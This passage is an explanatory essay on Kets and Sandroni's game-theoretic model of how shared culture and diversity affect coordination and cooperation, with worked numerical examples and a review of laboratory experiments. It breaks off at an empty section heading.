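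In global games, a more distantly related class of models, each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. A hunter whose estimate leaves her undecided between stag and hare thinks her partner's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than hers, so she acts as if her partner had an even chance of hunting stag. When the inaccuracies are very small, this reasoning leads everyone to hunt hare if a stag is worth less than 6 and stag if it is worth more.

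Kets and Sandroni point out that this prediction is the same for every society, so global games can't explain why two societies with identical payoffs behave differently. They add that global games don't allow for hunters going after different animals, except in rare borderline cases. Their own model gives the same answer as a global game when the valley has no shared culture, that is, when *q* is close to one half. Hunters then learn nothing from their impulses and again expect half of the others to hunt stag.

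### Can anyone test a theory of impulses?

Researchers usually can't observe people's first inclinations, so someone who chose *q* and *d* freely after the fact could explain a great deal of behavior. The choice of assumptions about beliefs matters even more in the general version of the theory, where Kets and colleagues acknowledge that without any restrictions, every correlated equilibrium could be an introspective equilibrium.

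Kets and Sandroni reply that their main predictions concern the direction of change and hold for every *q* and *d* that the model allows. For example, if payoffs determine what people choose in a homogeneous society, they must also do so in an evenly split one with the same culture strength. It would count against the model if, at certain stakes, everyone in a homogeneous group chose stag whichever action was culturally salient, while people in a comparable mixed group followed their impulses. Kets and Sandroni also mention an experimental method that Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman developed in 2015 to record people's instinctive choices before they have had time to think.

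This reply is convincing about the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size. With *q* at 0.9, splitting the valley evenly narrows the range in which hunters follow their impulses from 0.18–0.82 to 0.308–0.692. With *q* at 0.6, the range narrows from 0.48–0.52 to 0.488–0.512, a change an experimenter would probably miss. Finding out whether diversity makes much difference in a particular place would require measuring *q* and *d* there.

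### What if payoffs affect impulses, or preferences differ?

Kets and Sandroni also assume that impulses don't depend on payoffs. They consider this reasonable for decisions with a strong cultural, moral or ideological component, but perhaps too strong elsewhere. For example, people might well think of stag first more often if a stag were worth 12 instead of 4. Kets and Sandroni say their results hold as long as payoffs don't entirely determine impulses. Kets and colleagues explain that people's reasoning usually reaches the same conclusion after a moderate change in their starting points, and that an impulse that moves in the same direction as the payoffs only reinforces the payoffs' effect.

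Suppose raising the value of a stag to 12 also raises the probability that stag is culturally salient from 50 to 70 percent. In the homogeneous valley, a hunter with a hare impulse now expects 26 percent of the others to have a stag impulse, instead of 18 percent. This is above the 25 percent he needs, so he switches to stag. The homogeneous and split valleys behaved differently at this value in the earlier calculation, but now they behave the same. Homogeneous societies still need a larger increase in payoff than diverse ones before they switch, but the gap appears at different payoffs.

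Differences in preferences are a more serious problem. Kets and Sandroni show that their results hold if people's preferences differ a little. If preferences differ a lot, culture has no effect on the outcome, as in a global game.

Suppose that a stag is worth 6 to everyone, while hunters value a hare at anything from 0 to 6, with every value equally common. At level 1 in the homogeneous valley, hunters with a stag impulse expect 82 percent of the others to hunt stag and those with a hare impulse expect 18 percent, a gap of 64 percentage points. But some hunters value a hare so much, or so little, that they ignore their impulses. At level 2, hunters allow for this and expect 70 and 30 percent, a gap of 41 points. At level 3 the gap is 26 points, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. Eventually everyone expects half of the others to hunt stag, and people hunt stag if they value a hare at less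 than 3. The evenly split valley reaches the same outcome in fewer steps.

Here it matters that people reason without limit. If hunters stopped after two or three steps, their impulses would still influence them, and the two valleys would still differ. How much preferences vary also matters. If hunters valued a hare at between 1.5 and 4.5, everyone in the homogeneous valley would follow their impulse, but impulses would again lose their influence in the evenly split valley. Tastes and circumstances vary widely in real societies, so the model's predictions are most plausible for choices whose payoffs are similar for most people.

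### When the reasoning never settles

The process may also never end. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each has an impulse to go to their own favorite, each will see at level 1 that it is better to go to the other's. At level 2 each expects the other to switch, so both return to their own favorite, and the reasoning alternates forever. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta point out in *Coordination and Sophistication* (2022) that no introspective equilibrium exists when the chain of best responses doesn't converge. Kets and Sandroni leave open how far their existence results extend beyond the games they study.

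In Alaoui and colleagues' model, people stop reasoning when further thought no longer seems worth the effort. Someone who much prefers one concert to the other will tend to stop reasoning at their favorite. A friend who believes they are the one who has thought further ahead will expect this and give in. The model therefore predicts that two people will coordinate more often if they agree on which of them is the more sophisticated thinker, and that they will end up at the less sophisticated one's favorite.

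They tested this by measuring people's strategic sophistication, labeling them high or low by score, and having them play a version of the concert game. A player's favorite outcome paid 51 or 70, and the other player's favorite paid 50. Pairs with different labels coordinated more often than pairs with the same label, and the extra coordination was on the low scorer's favorite. The difference helped because both players could see which of them was likely to give in, whereas cultural distance in Kets and Sandroni's model leaves people with less information about what the other will do.

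## Do people predict members of their own culture better?

The hunters in Kets and Sandroni's valley use their own reactions to predict other people's, and they take into account that this works less well for outsiders. Experiments show fairly clearly that people reason from their own reactions, but it is much less clear that they adjust correctly for outsiders.

### Guessing from one's own inclinations

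False consensus is the tendency to assume that other people are like oneself. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2012), in *Trust, Values and False Consensus*, studied it with 124 students in Rome who played a trust game. One player, the sender, started with €10.50 and could send up to €10 to a receiver. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the receiver chose how much to give back. Receivers stated in advance what they would return for every amount they might get, which measured their trustworthiness. All the players also estimated what other receivers would return on average and earned money for accuracy. They played up to 12 rounds, with a new anonymous partner and a randomly drawn role each time.

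Trustworthy players expected much more of others, even though everyone was making estimates about the same pool of students. In the first three rounds, a student who would return 10 percent of the money typically expected others to return about 16 percent, while a student who would return half expected about 46 percent. In rounds 10 to 12, those expectations were 11 and 29 percent, so experience narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap, because in a related experiment the link between trustworthiness and beliefs grew stronger when accuracy paid four times as much.

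Calling this consensus "false" may be a little harsh. In Kets and Sandroni's model, hunters with different impulses hold very different beliefs about their group, yet all reason correctly from what they know. The students also had little chance to learn, because they saw what a receiver returned only when they had sent something as the sender, which happened about three times in nine rounds.

Still, wrong beliefs cost them money. Butler and colleagues ran a one-round version online with another 122 students, in which trustworthy people tended to overestimate what others would return. Senders who estimated within 10 percentage points of the truth earned about 18 percent more than those who were too pessimistic. Senders who were too optimistic did little better than the pessimists.

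All of these students attended the same university. The results support the idea that people begin with their own reaction, but they can't show whether people rely on it less when dealing with someone from another culture.

### Predictions across countries

Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, had more than 1,000 people, mostly in India and the United States, play a coordination game online. Two players each picked one of three ways to divide some money: 30 cents each, 50 for the first player and 20 for the second, or the reverse. They got the money only if they picked the same division. Most people picked the equal division, but people in India picked an unequal one significantly more often than people in the United States.

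Some players even picked the division that gave them only 20 cents, though not necessarily out of generosity. Suppose a player thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the partner will hold out for 50 cents and a 35 percent chance that the partner will pick the equal division. Settling for 20 cents is then worth 12 cents on average, while picking the equal division is worth only 10.5.

Indian players could usually predict that other Indian players would aim for an unequal division, according to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a summary by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. But they wrongly expected Americans to do the same, and Americans wrongly expected Indians to play as Americans did. Jackson said players would "project their own culture onto the other culture."

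Prediction across cultures doesn't always fail, though. Durham University (2022) described an experiment in which people in China and the United States played a prisoner's dilemma and estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate. The Americans cooperated more than the Chinese and expected too much cooperation from Chinese partners, as they would if they were projecting their own behavior onto them. The Chinese participants, however, predicted the Americans accurately, perhaps because they knew more about the other culture than the Americans did.

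Different choices don't prove that people have different expectations, either. Indian players might have minded unequal divisions less, which would be a difference in preferences. A larger experiment, *Honour, Competition, and Cooperation*, measured both people's own honor values and the values they think are normal in their society. Its 3,371 participants, from 13 societies, then made decisions for real money in a contest and a coordination game. Measuring both kinds of values helps separate what people want from what they expect of others.

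It would also help to know what stands out to people before they play. *A notion of prominence for games* (2021) proposed estimating this from how often a word appears in large collections of text, such as Google Books. This measure could give researchers some evidence about impulses that is independent of the choices they are trying to explain.

### Merging two small cultures

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to know why their people misjudge each other. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) avoided this problem by creating very small cultures in the laboratory. They gave pairs of students the same 16 pictures of offices. One student, the manager, had to describe eight of the pictures so that the other, the employee, could pick them out in the right order. The faster they finished, the more they both earned.

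The first round took 249 seconds on average, because managers described at length who was sitting where and what they were wearing. By the twentieth round, the pairs had developed a shorthand and needed 48 seconds. One pair called a picture "PowerPoint," while others called it "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling."

The experimenters then formed each merged firm from two pairs, leaving out one student. The manager kept the old employee, gained one from the other pair, and described pictures to both for 10 more rounds. The average time rose to 130 seconds in the first of these rounds. Over the first five it was 111 seconds, compared with 52 in the last five before the merger. All 11 merged firms slowed down. Their larger size doesn't seem to have caused this, since five groups that had three members from the start learned as fast as the pairs.

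Even the old employees got slower while managers tried to explain things to the newcomers. One manager kept mentioning the coffee mugs in a picture, but the new employee knew that picture as "cupboard in back." They spent almost a minute on it, although the picture showed both the mugs and the cupboard.

Before the merger, the students forecast how long the merged firm would take on average. They had seen both pairs' results and could earn up to $10 for a good forecast. The average forecast was 69 seconds, but the actual time was 86. Of the 43 students whose forecasts counted, 33 were too optimistic.

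They also tended to blame each other. New employees rated their new manager's competence 4.8 out of 9, after rating their old manager's 6.7. The old employees rated the newcomer below the manager, although they recognized that the newcomer had the harder job. The two groups differed only in a few nicknames for pictures, but an observer might well have concluded that they disliked each other.

Unlike the hunters in the model, the students could talk, and this helped. Even in their first round, the merged firms were much faster than the pairs had been in theirs, and by the last five rounds they were down to 61 seconds.

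### Insiders, outsiders and payoffs

Le Coq, Tremewan and Wagner (2015), in *On the effects of group identity in strategic environments*, tested whether people play differently when they know that a partner is an outsider. They sorted students into groups by their preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky and let the members of each group chat online. Each student then played with someone from either the same group or the other one.

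In the first experiment, 96 students in Konstanz, Germany, played a centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or to continue for higher stakes. Given the payoffs, players who cared only about their own earnings should have stopped only if they were more than six-sevenths sure that their partner would stop at the next turn. Students kept going longer with outsiders than with insiders, although the difference was only weakly significant. They earned 58 points on average with outsiders and 35 with insiders. If people cared more about insiders, they should have kept going longer with them. *Social Centipedes*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes the result to people seeing insiders as similar to themselves and therefore predictable, which makes them more often sure enough to stop.

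The second experiment, with 120 students in Vienna, used stag hunts with three options: a safe one, a risky one that paid the most if both players chose it, and one in between. Le Coq and colleagues varied the payoffs so that the best reply to a random partner changed between games. Students facing outsiders chose this best reply 56 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those facing insiders. This fits Kets and Sandroni's model, in which people who can't guess an outsider's impulse pay more attention to the payoffs.

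The evidence is not strong. The percentages come from 36 of 64 students and 23 of 56, and in two of the five games the difference went the other way. When asked what they expected, students facing outsiders did not describe their partners as more random. Students may also have thought outsiders were less skilled at the game, which is another reason to treat a partner's choice as random.

Chen and Chen (2011), in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, found a clear advantage for insiders. They had 216 people, nearly all University of Michigan students, play a two-person game 50 times with changing partners. Each player chose an effort between 110 and 170, then received the lower of the two efforts minus three-quarters of their own. Each earned 42.5 if both chose 170, but only 27.5 if both chose 110. For a player choosing between those two efforts, the risk parameter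 is three-quarters, as in Skyrms's stag hunt.

In sessions without groups, effort drifted downward. Assigning people to groups with red or green cards made no significant difference. But when group members first discussed a puzzle about paintings online, those who then played with each other chose about 24 units more effort than people in sessions without groups. Those who played with outsiders chose about the same effort as people without groups.

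Chen and Chen explain this by insiders' concern for each other's earnings. In their model, someone who gives the partner's earnings a third of the weight, and their own two-thirds, needs to be only 50 percent sure of a high-effort partner instead of 75 percent. (Insiders also met only five different partners, while people in the sessions without groups met up to eleven, and Chen and Chen acknowledge that this may have mattered.)

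Kets and Sandroni's model allows for this result, even though they predict that inefficient lock-in will be less common in mixed groups. With a risk parameter of three-quarters, mixed groups can also do worse in the model, as when everyone in the evenly split valley hunts hare. It is harder to explain with the model why insiders moved toward the highest effort in all three sessions that followed a group discussion, because shared impulses could just as easily have led them to low effort.

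Two of the games in Vienna allow a better test of the prediction, because their payoffs make the risky option the best reply to a random partner. In such games, Kets and Sandroni would expect people to choose the risky option more often with outsiders, while an explanation based on concern for insiders implies that they would choose it more often with insiders. The risky option was chosen by 20 of the 30 students facing outsiders and 14 of the 25 facing insiders. This slightly favors Kets and Sandroni, but the samples are too small to settle the matter.

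### Real groups

People favor their own group outside the laboratory too. The British Psychological Society reported on an experiment in which people in 42 countries decided how much money to send to a partner. They sent more to compatriots than to foreigners in every country, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. People could send more to compatriots because they care more about them, even if they are no better at predicting their behavior.

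A shared culture can also make it harder to reach a good outcome. *Learning to cooperate in a culture of honour* (Ideas for India, 2019) described a repeated coordination game played by 122 high- and low-caste men in 10 villages in rural Uttar Pradesh. Most low-caste pairs quickly settled into efficient cooperation, but most high-caste pairs did not. The researchers wrote for Brookings that cultures seem to differ in whether a loss caused by someone else's action counts as an insult. If so, the high-caste men may have understood each other well and still failed to cooperate.

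### Do people know when they are guessing badly?

In another experiment, described in the magazine Nautilus, people saw how a stranger had responded to a statement about a social or political issue and predicted the stranger's views on other statements. They were right just over half the time when the stranger had agreed with them about the first statement, but 39 percent of the time when the stranger had disagreed. Their confidence was about the same in both cases, at 74 and 72 percent. People who disagree about one statement may still belong to the same culture, but Jackson and Xing's players and Weber and Camerer's students were also overconfident.

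This matters for Kets and Sandroni's argument because the hunters in their model know how little they know about outsiders. That is why everyone in the evenly split valley hunts hare when a stag is worth 4. If hunters with a stag impulse instead assumed that outsiders were like their own group, they would expect 82 percent of the other hunters to share their impulse. They would then hunt stag and earn 2.77 on average, not the 3.28 they expected. Diversity would not change anyone's first choice, but it would lead to more failed hunts. The hunters might eventually learn to allow for outsiders better, or they might decide, as some of the students in the merged firms did, that the newcomers were no good.

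So people from different cultures make different choices in the same game, and they often predict each other badly. But the experiments do not establish that people know they predict outsiders badly, and in the model, diversity makes people more cautious only if they know this. The best evidence that they do comes from an experiment by Le Coq and colleagues, in which the groups differed only in their taste in paintings.

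## Why could diversity reduce cooperation in repeated dealings?

Two strangers who start doing business together must first decide whether to risk being cheated. Kets and Sandroni model this decision as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When two groups mix, a person with an impulse to cooperate becomes less likely to meet someone with the same impulse.

In a numerical example, each partner gets 5 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0, or −1 in a harsher version. The discount factor δ is 0.6.

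### One choice at the start

Each player comes to the first round with an impulse to cooperate or defect. In every later round, both players have an impulse to cooperate if both cooperated in the round before, and an impulse to defect otherwise.

At level 0 of the reasoning process, people follow these impulses throughout. Someone whose first impulse is to cooperate therefore plays grim trigger. Someone whose first impulse is to defect always defects, because the pair never has the round of mutual cooperation that would change the impulse.

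At level 1, each person looks for the best reply to such partners. One defection ends cooperation permanently, so it makes no sense to cooperate after either person has defected. It also makes no sense to cooperate for a few rounds and then cheat. Every round with a grim-trigger partner offers the same choice, so if cheating is worthwhile at all, it is best done in the first round. That leaves grim trigger and always defecting, and people at higher levels face the same two options. Kets and Sandroni prove that the repeated game is equivalent to a single game with these options, which they call the reduced game.

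Its payoffs are averages per round. With δ at 0.6, the first round counts for 40 percent of the average and all later rounds together for 60 percent. In the milder version, this gives:

| Your strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 5 | 0.6 |
| Always defect | 4.6 | 1 |

Someone who always defects against a grim-trigger partner, for example, gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6.

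### What goes into the risk parameter

Against a cooperative partner, grim trigger earns 0.4 more than always defecting. Against a defector, it earns 0.4 less. A person should therefore try to cooperate only if more than half of possible partners will do the same, so the risk parameter is 0.5. The general formula is

ρ = (1 − δ)(u_dd − u_cd) / [(1 − δ)(u_cc + u_dd − u_cd − u_dc) + δ(u_cc − u_dd)].

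The first letter after each *u* is a person's own action and the second is the partner's, so u_cd is the payoff from cooperating with a defector. The numerator is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of also defecting. This loss is multiplied by 1 − δ, the weight of the first round, because it happens only once.

The ratio ρ is this loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain from cooperating with a cooperator. The gain is the benefit of mutual cooperation in all later rounds, δ(u_cc − u_dd), minus the temptation to cheat in the first round, (1 − δ)(u_dc − u_cc). If the exploited partner gets −1 instead of 0, the loss doubles to 0.8 while the gain stays at 0.4, and ρ rises to 0.67.

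The formula applies only if the gain is positive, which in this example requires δ to be above five-ninths. If people are less patient than that, nobody cooperates in any society. (Below one half, the formula gives negative numbers, which would wrongly suggest that everyone cooperates.) This condition does not depend on the payoff u_cd, so a larger loss from being exploited does not remove the cooperative equilibrium. It does make people less willing to try for it, a prediction that experimenters have tested.

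### How much initial trust people need

In the valley, stag and hare were equally likely to be culturally salient. Here, a group's initial trust, *p*, is the probability that cooperating is culturally salient for that group, and it can be anything between 0 and 1. Culture strength is again 0.9.

Kets and Sandroni's example also sets the connection between the two groups at 0.05. If this is a covariance, cooperating is salient for both groups at once 5 percentage points more often than it would be if the groups were independent. When *p* is one half, this corresponds to a cultural distance of 0.8, the value used for the valley.

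Suppose *p* is 0.4. On average, 42 percent of people have an impulse to cooperate (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1). A woman with this impulse treats it as evidence about everyone else. She now thinks there is an 86 percent chance that cooperating is salient for her group, and expects 79 percent of her group but only 50 percent of the other group to share her impulse. She therefore expects 79 percent of possible partners to share it in a homogeneous society, and 64 percent in an evenly split one.

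If she gets 0 when exploited, she needs to expect a 50 percent chance that her partner will cooperate, and she will try to cooperate in either society. If she gets −1, she needs to expect a 67 percent chance. In that case, 33 percent of pairs cooperate in the homogeneous society, and people there earn an average of 2.57 per round. In the split society, expectations are about three percentage points too low, so no pairs cooperate and people earn 1 per round.

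The table shows the percentage of pairs who cooperate at different levels of initial trust.

| Initial trust | Homogeneous, exploited gets 0 | Evenly split, exploited gets 0 | Homogeneous, exploited gets −1 | Evenly split, exploited gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 33 | 27 | 33 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 49 | 43 | 49 | 43 |
| 0.85 | 69 | 100 | 69 | 67 |
| 0.92 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 74 |

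In the milder version, cooperation starts when *p* reaches about 0.10 in the homogeneous society and 0.18 in the split one. In the harsher version, these thresholds rise to about 0.21 and 0.45. The split society's threshold rises much more because people there have less reason to expect others to share their willingness to cooperate.

Even where people in both societies follow their impulses, the split society has fewer pairs in which both people cooperate. At *p* = 0.4 in the milder version, 42 percent of people cooperate in the first round in either society, but a person who cooperates meets a defector 36 percent of the time in the split society and 21 percent in the homogeneous one. Cooperation rates first differ in the second round, when cooperators whose partners defected stop cooperating.

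Kets and Sandroni compare a homogeneous society only with an evenly split one, but a much smaller minority can have the same effect, as it did among the stag hunters. At *p* = 0.4 in the harsher version, a minority of just over 15 percent is enough to stop everyone from cooperating.

### When diversity raises cooperation

At *p* = 0.85 in the milder version, every pair in the split society cooperates, compared with 69 percent in the homogeneous one. The difference comes from people whose first impulse is to defect. In the homogeneous society, such a person suspects that defecting is salient for everyone and expects only 41 percent of others to have an impulse to cooperate. In the split society, he still expects 41 percent of his own group to have that impulse, but 63 percent of the other group. The average is 52 percent, just above the 50 percent he needs to cooperate, so he overrides his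 impulse.

Kets and Sandroni show that, for any payoffs and discount factor, there is a threshold level of initial trust. The split society cooperates no more than the homogeneous one below this threshold, and no less above it. The threshold rises toward 1 as the loss from being exploited grows. Diversity therefore reduces cooperation if initial trust is low or the loss from being exploited is large.

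"Low" can include a wide range of values of *p*. In the milder version, the split society overtakes the homogeneous one only when *p* reaches 0.82. In the harsher version, it does not overtake it at any *p* up to about 0.95, the highest value at which the covariance can be 0.05.

"No more cooperation" includes cases where the two societies cooperate equally. Below *p* = 0.10, nobody cooperates in either society. If the payoff from being exploited is below −8, ρ is above 0.9 and nobody cooperates in either society at any level of trust, because even a person who is certain that cooperating is salient expects only 90 percent of others to feel the impulse. Diversity does the most harm when a homogeneous society has just enough confidence to cooperate and a diverse one doesn't.

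Cooperation also depends heavily on patience. At *p* = 0.4 in the harsher version, raising δ from 0.6 to 0.75 increases cooperation from zero to 100 percent in the split society but leaves it at 33 percent in the homogeneous one. Kets and Sandroni conclude that cooperation falls more in diverse communities when δ falls, perhaps because people move away more often, or when the loss from being exploited grows. That is true in this example but not always. At *p* = 0.15, going from the milder version to the harsher one ends all cooperation in the homogeneous society, while the split society already had none.

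### Can a pair recover from a bad start?

In the model, one defection gives both partners an impulse to defect from then on, so a pair who start badly never recover. Kets and Sandroni chose this rule because it resembles grim trigger, the usual benchmark, and makes the effect of culture easy to see, although real people seem to be less rigid.

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed 12 experiments and sorted the participants into three types. Defectors usually defected in every round. Cautious and strong cooperators cooperated at different rates in the first round, but both then followed a pattern called semi-grim. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, defined this pattern as cooperating after mutual cooperation, defecting after mutual defection, and choosing at random if only one person cooperated.

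The first two parts of semi-grim match Kets and Sandroni's assumption exactly. The third part doesn't, and it covers the mismatched pairs, who account for much of the harm from diversity. At *p* = 0.4 in the milder version, one person cooperates and the other defects at the start in 18 percent of homogeneous pairs and 30 percent of pairs in the split society. In the model, all of these pairs end up defecting. If a quarter of them ended up cooperating instead, the gap between the societies would shrink from 6 percentage points to 3. If half did, 42 percent of all pairs in each society would end up cooperating, and the gap would disappear. If more than half did, the split society would have more cooperation in the long run, because it has fewer pairs in which both people defect from the start.

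Semi-grim partners who randomized evenly would recover half the time if the relationship lasted long enough. So miscoordination at the start need not cause lasting harm. How much it causes depends on how people react to a single betrayal.

This calculation keeps first-round choices fixed, but a forgiving partner is more tempting to cheat. Suppose partners play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other person's last move. Against such a partner, someone could alternate between defecting and cooperating and get 10, 0, 10, 0 and so on. With δ at 0.6, this averages 6.25 per round, more than the 5 from steady cooperation. Grim trigger removes this opportunity because the partner defects forever after one defection. By assuming grim trigger, Kets and Sandroni make cooperation easier to sustain in both kinds of society, but they also make every failed attempt permanent.

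People also use different strategies. In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Dal Bó and Frechette asked participants to design strategies that would play in their place, and the choices included tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) reviewed research on such games and found that theory describes well the situations in which people cooperate, but has trouble predicting which strategies they use in relationships of uncertain length. This is fairly encouraging for Kets and Sandroni, because their main claim is about when people cooperate and could be right even if few people play grim trigger.

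### What if people misread each other?

Kets and Sandroni also assume that partners always see each other's actions correctly. In practice, a late delivery may look like cheating. Suppose each round of mutual cooperation has a 5 percent chance of looking like a betrayal, after which both partners defect for good. In the milder version, two grim-trigger players now average 4.72 per round instead of 5, barely more than the 4.6 from cheating. The gain from cooperating falls from 0.4 to 0.12 while the loss from being exploited stays the same, so ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.77.

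Cooperation then starts at *p* = 0.36 instead of 0.10 in the homogeneous society, and at 0.66 instead of 0.18 in the split one. If the chance of a misunderstanding is above about 7 percent, nobody cooperates in either society. These numbers hold only if misunderstandings are equally common in both. If people misread outsiders more often than their own group, as seems likely, the split society would do even worse. Partners who forgave an occasional apparent betrayal would suffer less from mistakes, but they would again be easier to exploit.

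### What if people can see a partner's group?

So far, people in the split society have not known which group their partner belongs to, so they respond to the average of the two. This lets Kets and Sandroni analyze a pair in the same way as a whole population. They say that their results also hold when group membership is visible. The same calculations, done separately for each kind of partner, bear this out but change the pattern. In the milder version, these are the levels of *p* at which people change their behavior:

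| Partner | Some people cooperate from | Everyone cooperates from |
|---|---|---|
| Own group | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Other group | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Unknown, evenly split society | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Between 0.10 and 0.41, people with an impulse to cooperate act on it with their own group but defect against outsiders. As with the hunter who goes for stag only with a partner from home, this doesn't require any ill will toward outsiders.

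Seeing a partner's group can raise or lower cooperation. In the harsher version at *p* = 0.4, nobody in the split society cooperates with a partner whose group is unknown. If groups are visible, a third of same-group pairs cooperate and no mixed pairs do, so about 17 percent of all pairs cooperate. In the milder version at *p* = 0.3, visibility lowers cooperation from about 20 percent of pairs to between 12 and 13 percent, because people who would have cooperated with a partner whose group was unknown refuse to cooperate with a known outsider.

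At higher levels of trust, the model oddly predicts more cooperation between groups than within them. In the milder version at *p* = 0.7, all mixed pairs cooperate but only 57 percent of same-group pairs do. People with an impulse to defect take it as a sign that others in their own group may defect too, but as a weaker sign about the other group, so they still cooperate with outsiders. When people can see who belongs to which group, the split society overtakes the homogeneous one at *p* = 0.59 instead of 0.82.

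An explanation based on loyalty would predict the opposite. In *Do Individualists and Collectivists Cooperate Differently?*, Hajikhameneh, Kimbrough and Stoddard (2023) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with members of their own group and members of another. They predicted that collectivists, who tend to see people as members of connected groups, would cooperate more with insiders and forgive them more readily. Kets and Sandroni's model makes the same prediction about cooperation when initial trust is fairly low, so the two explanations can be told apart only in a high-trust setting.

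### Not knowing how far a partner trusts you

Diversity could also make people unsure how much others trust them. Lukyanov and Li (2025), in *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*, study this in a prisoner's dilemma that two people play only once. Some players are honest and always cooperate. The rest are strategic, but feel guilty if they cheat an honest partner. Lukyanov and Li compare two settings. In one, both players hold the same belief about the chance of meeting an honest partner, and know that they do. In the other, each player knows only their own belief.

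Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Cheating a cooperator pays 2.5, minus a moral cost of 3 if the victim is honest. Cooperating with a defector costs something between 0 and 1, which varies from person to person. If beliefs are private, a partner's belief is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Lukyanov and Li's equations then give these percentages of strategic people who cooperate:

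| Believed chance that the partner is honest | Belief is shared and known | Beliefs are private |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29 | 0 |
| 40% | 50 | 30 |
| 48% | 83 | 100 |

As in Kets and Sandroni's proposition, diversity reduces cooperation when trust is low and raises it when trust is high. The effect reverses here at a belief of about 43 percent. Averaged over all possible beliefs, 64 percent of strategic people cooperate when beliefs are shared, compared with 58 percent when they are private.

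The reason is quite different from the one in Kets and Sandroni's reduced game, though, where people become more willing to cooperate when they expect more cooperation from others. In this example, as long as the chance of an honest partner is below 50 percent, expecting a strategic partner to cooperate mainly makes it more tempting to exploit them. When beliefs are private, a strategic partner cooperates 58 percent of the time, whatever one's own belief. Someone who puts the chance of an honest partner at 30 percent is therefore more tempted than they would be with a partner known to share that belief, who would cooperate only 29 percent of the time. Someone who puts the chance at 48 percent is less tempted than they would be with a partner known to share their belief.

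Lukyanov and Li say that diversity helps at high trust because the game comes to resemble a coordination game. In this example, that happens only above 50 percent, where everyone cooperates whether beliefs are shared or private. Diversity helps only below that point, so their explanation doesn't fit the example.

The two models also have different policy implications. Kets and Sandroni suggest promoting cooperation by helping people develop shared expectations about when to cooperate. Lukyanov and Li's results imply that telling everyone how common honest people are would raise cooperation where it is low but could reduce it where it is already high. They propose testing this in a laboratory by pairing some participants with a computer that always cooperates and telling only some groups the chance of this pairing.

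## Does strategic uncertainty reduce cooperation in practice?

In Kets and Sandroni's model, people may refuse to cooperate even where mutual cooperation would be stable, because they aren't sure enough that their partner will cooperate. Economists have tested for this kind of caution in many laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They varied the payoffs, the group size or what people could say to each other, but not the mix of cultures.

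### When being exploited costs more

Experimenters call the risk parameter ρ the "size of the basin of attraction of always defecting". The basin is the range of beliefs that make defecting the better choice, so if ρ is 0.8, the basin covers four-fifths of all possible beliefs. Experimenters set the measure to 1 where cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

To compare experiments, researchers rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Suppose that cheating a cooperator pays 2 on this scale, and that there is a 0.75 probability of another round. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium whatever the loss from being exploited, but that loss has a large effect on ρ:

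| Loss from being exploited | Lowest δ that allows a cooperative equilibrium | ρ when δ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Economists have often assumed that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it, which would imply the same behavior in all three rows. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels proposed a stricter criterion that takes the loss into account and amounts to requiring that ρ be at most one half. In this example, δ must be at least 0.67 if the loss is 1 and at least 0.9 if the loss is 8. Their criterion predicted behavior well in their experiment, which included both games with δ at 0.75. Very few people cooperated when the loss was 8. In a later experiment with a loss of 1 and otherwise equivalent payoffs, half did.

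*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. Participants typically played many repeated games, each with a new partner. By the seventh game, increasing the loss by 1 on the rescaled payoffs reduced first-round cooperation by about 8 percentage points, with the temptation to cheat and δ held constant.

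People certain that their partner would play grim trigger would have no reason to care about this loss, since they would never suffer it. So the effect suggests that participants had doubts about their partners. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people who hate earning less than their partner might also become more cautious as the loss grows.

### How closely cooperation follows ρ

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, used the pooled data to estimate how often experienced players cooperate at different values of ρ:

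| ρ | Cooperation in the first round (%) | Cooperation in later rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 84 | 72 |
| 0.33 | 50 | 37 |
| 0.69 | 24 | 16 |

Most of the change occurs when ρ is below one half. Above that, cooperation is low and falls only slightly as ρ rises.

A ρ below one half does not guarantee cooperation, though. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that, by the seventh game, 56 percent of people cooperated in the first round of such games, compared with 16 percent in the others. In one game with ρ at about 0.05, 86 percent cooperated, but only about a third did in another with ρ at 0.35.

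The decline is more gradual than in Kets and Sandroni's model. For a homogeneous society with a culture strength of 0.9, where cooperating and defecting are equally likely to be salient, the model predicts first-round cooperation of 100, 50 and 50 percent at the three values in the table. People in the model have only two possible impulses and therefore only two possible beliefs, while real participants probably have a wider range of beliefs. The predictions depend on invented values of *q* and *p*, so the mismatch doesn't refute the model.

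### What experience changes

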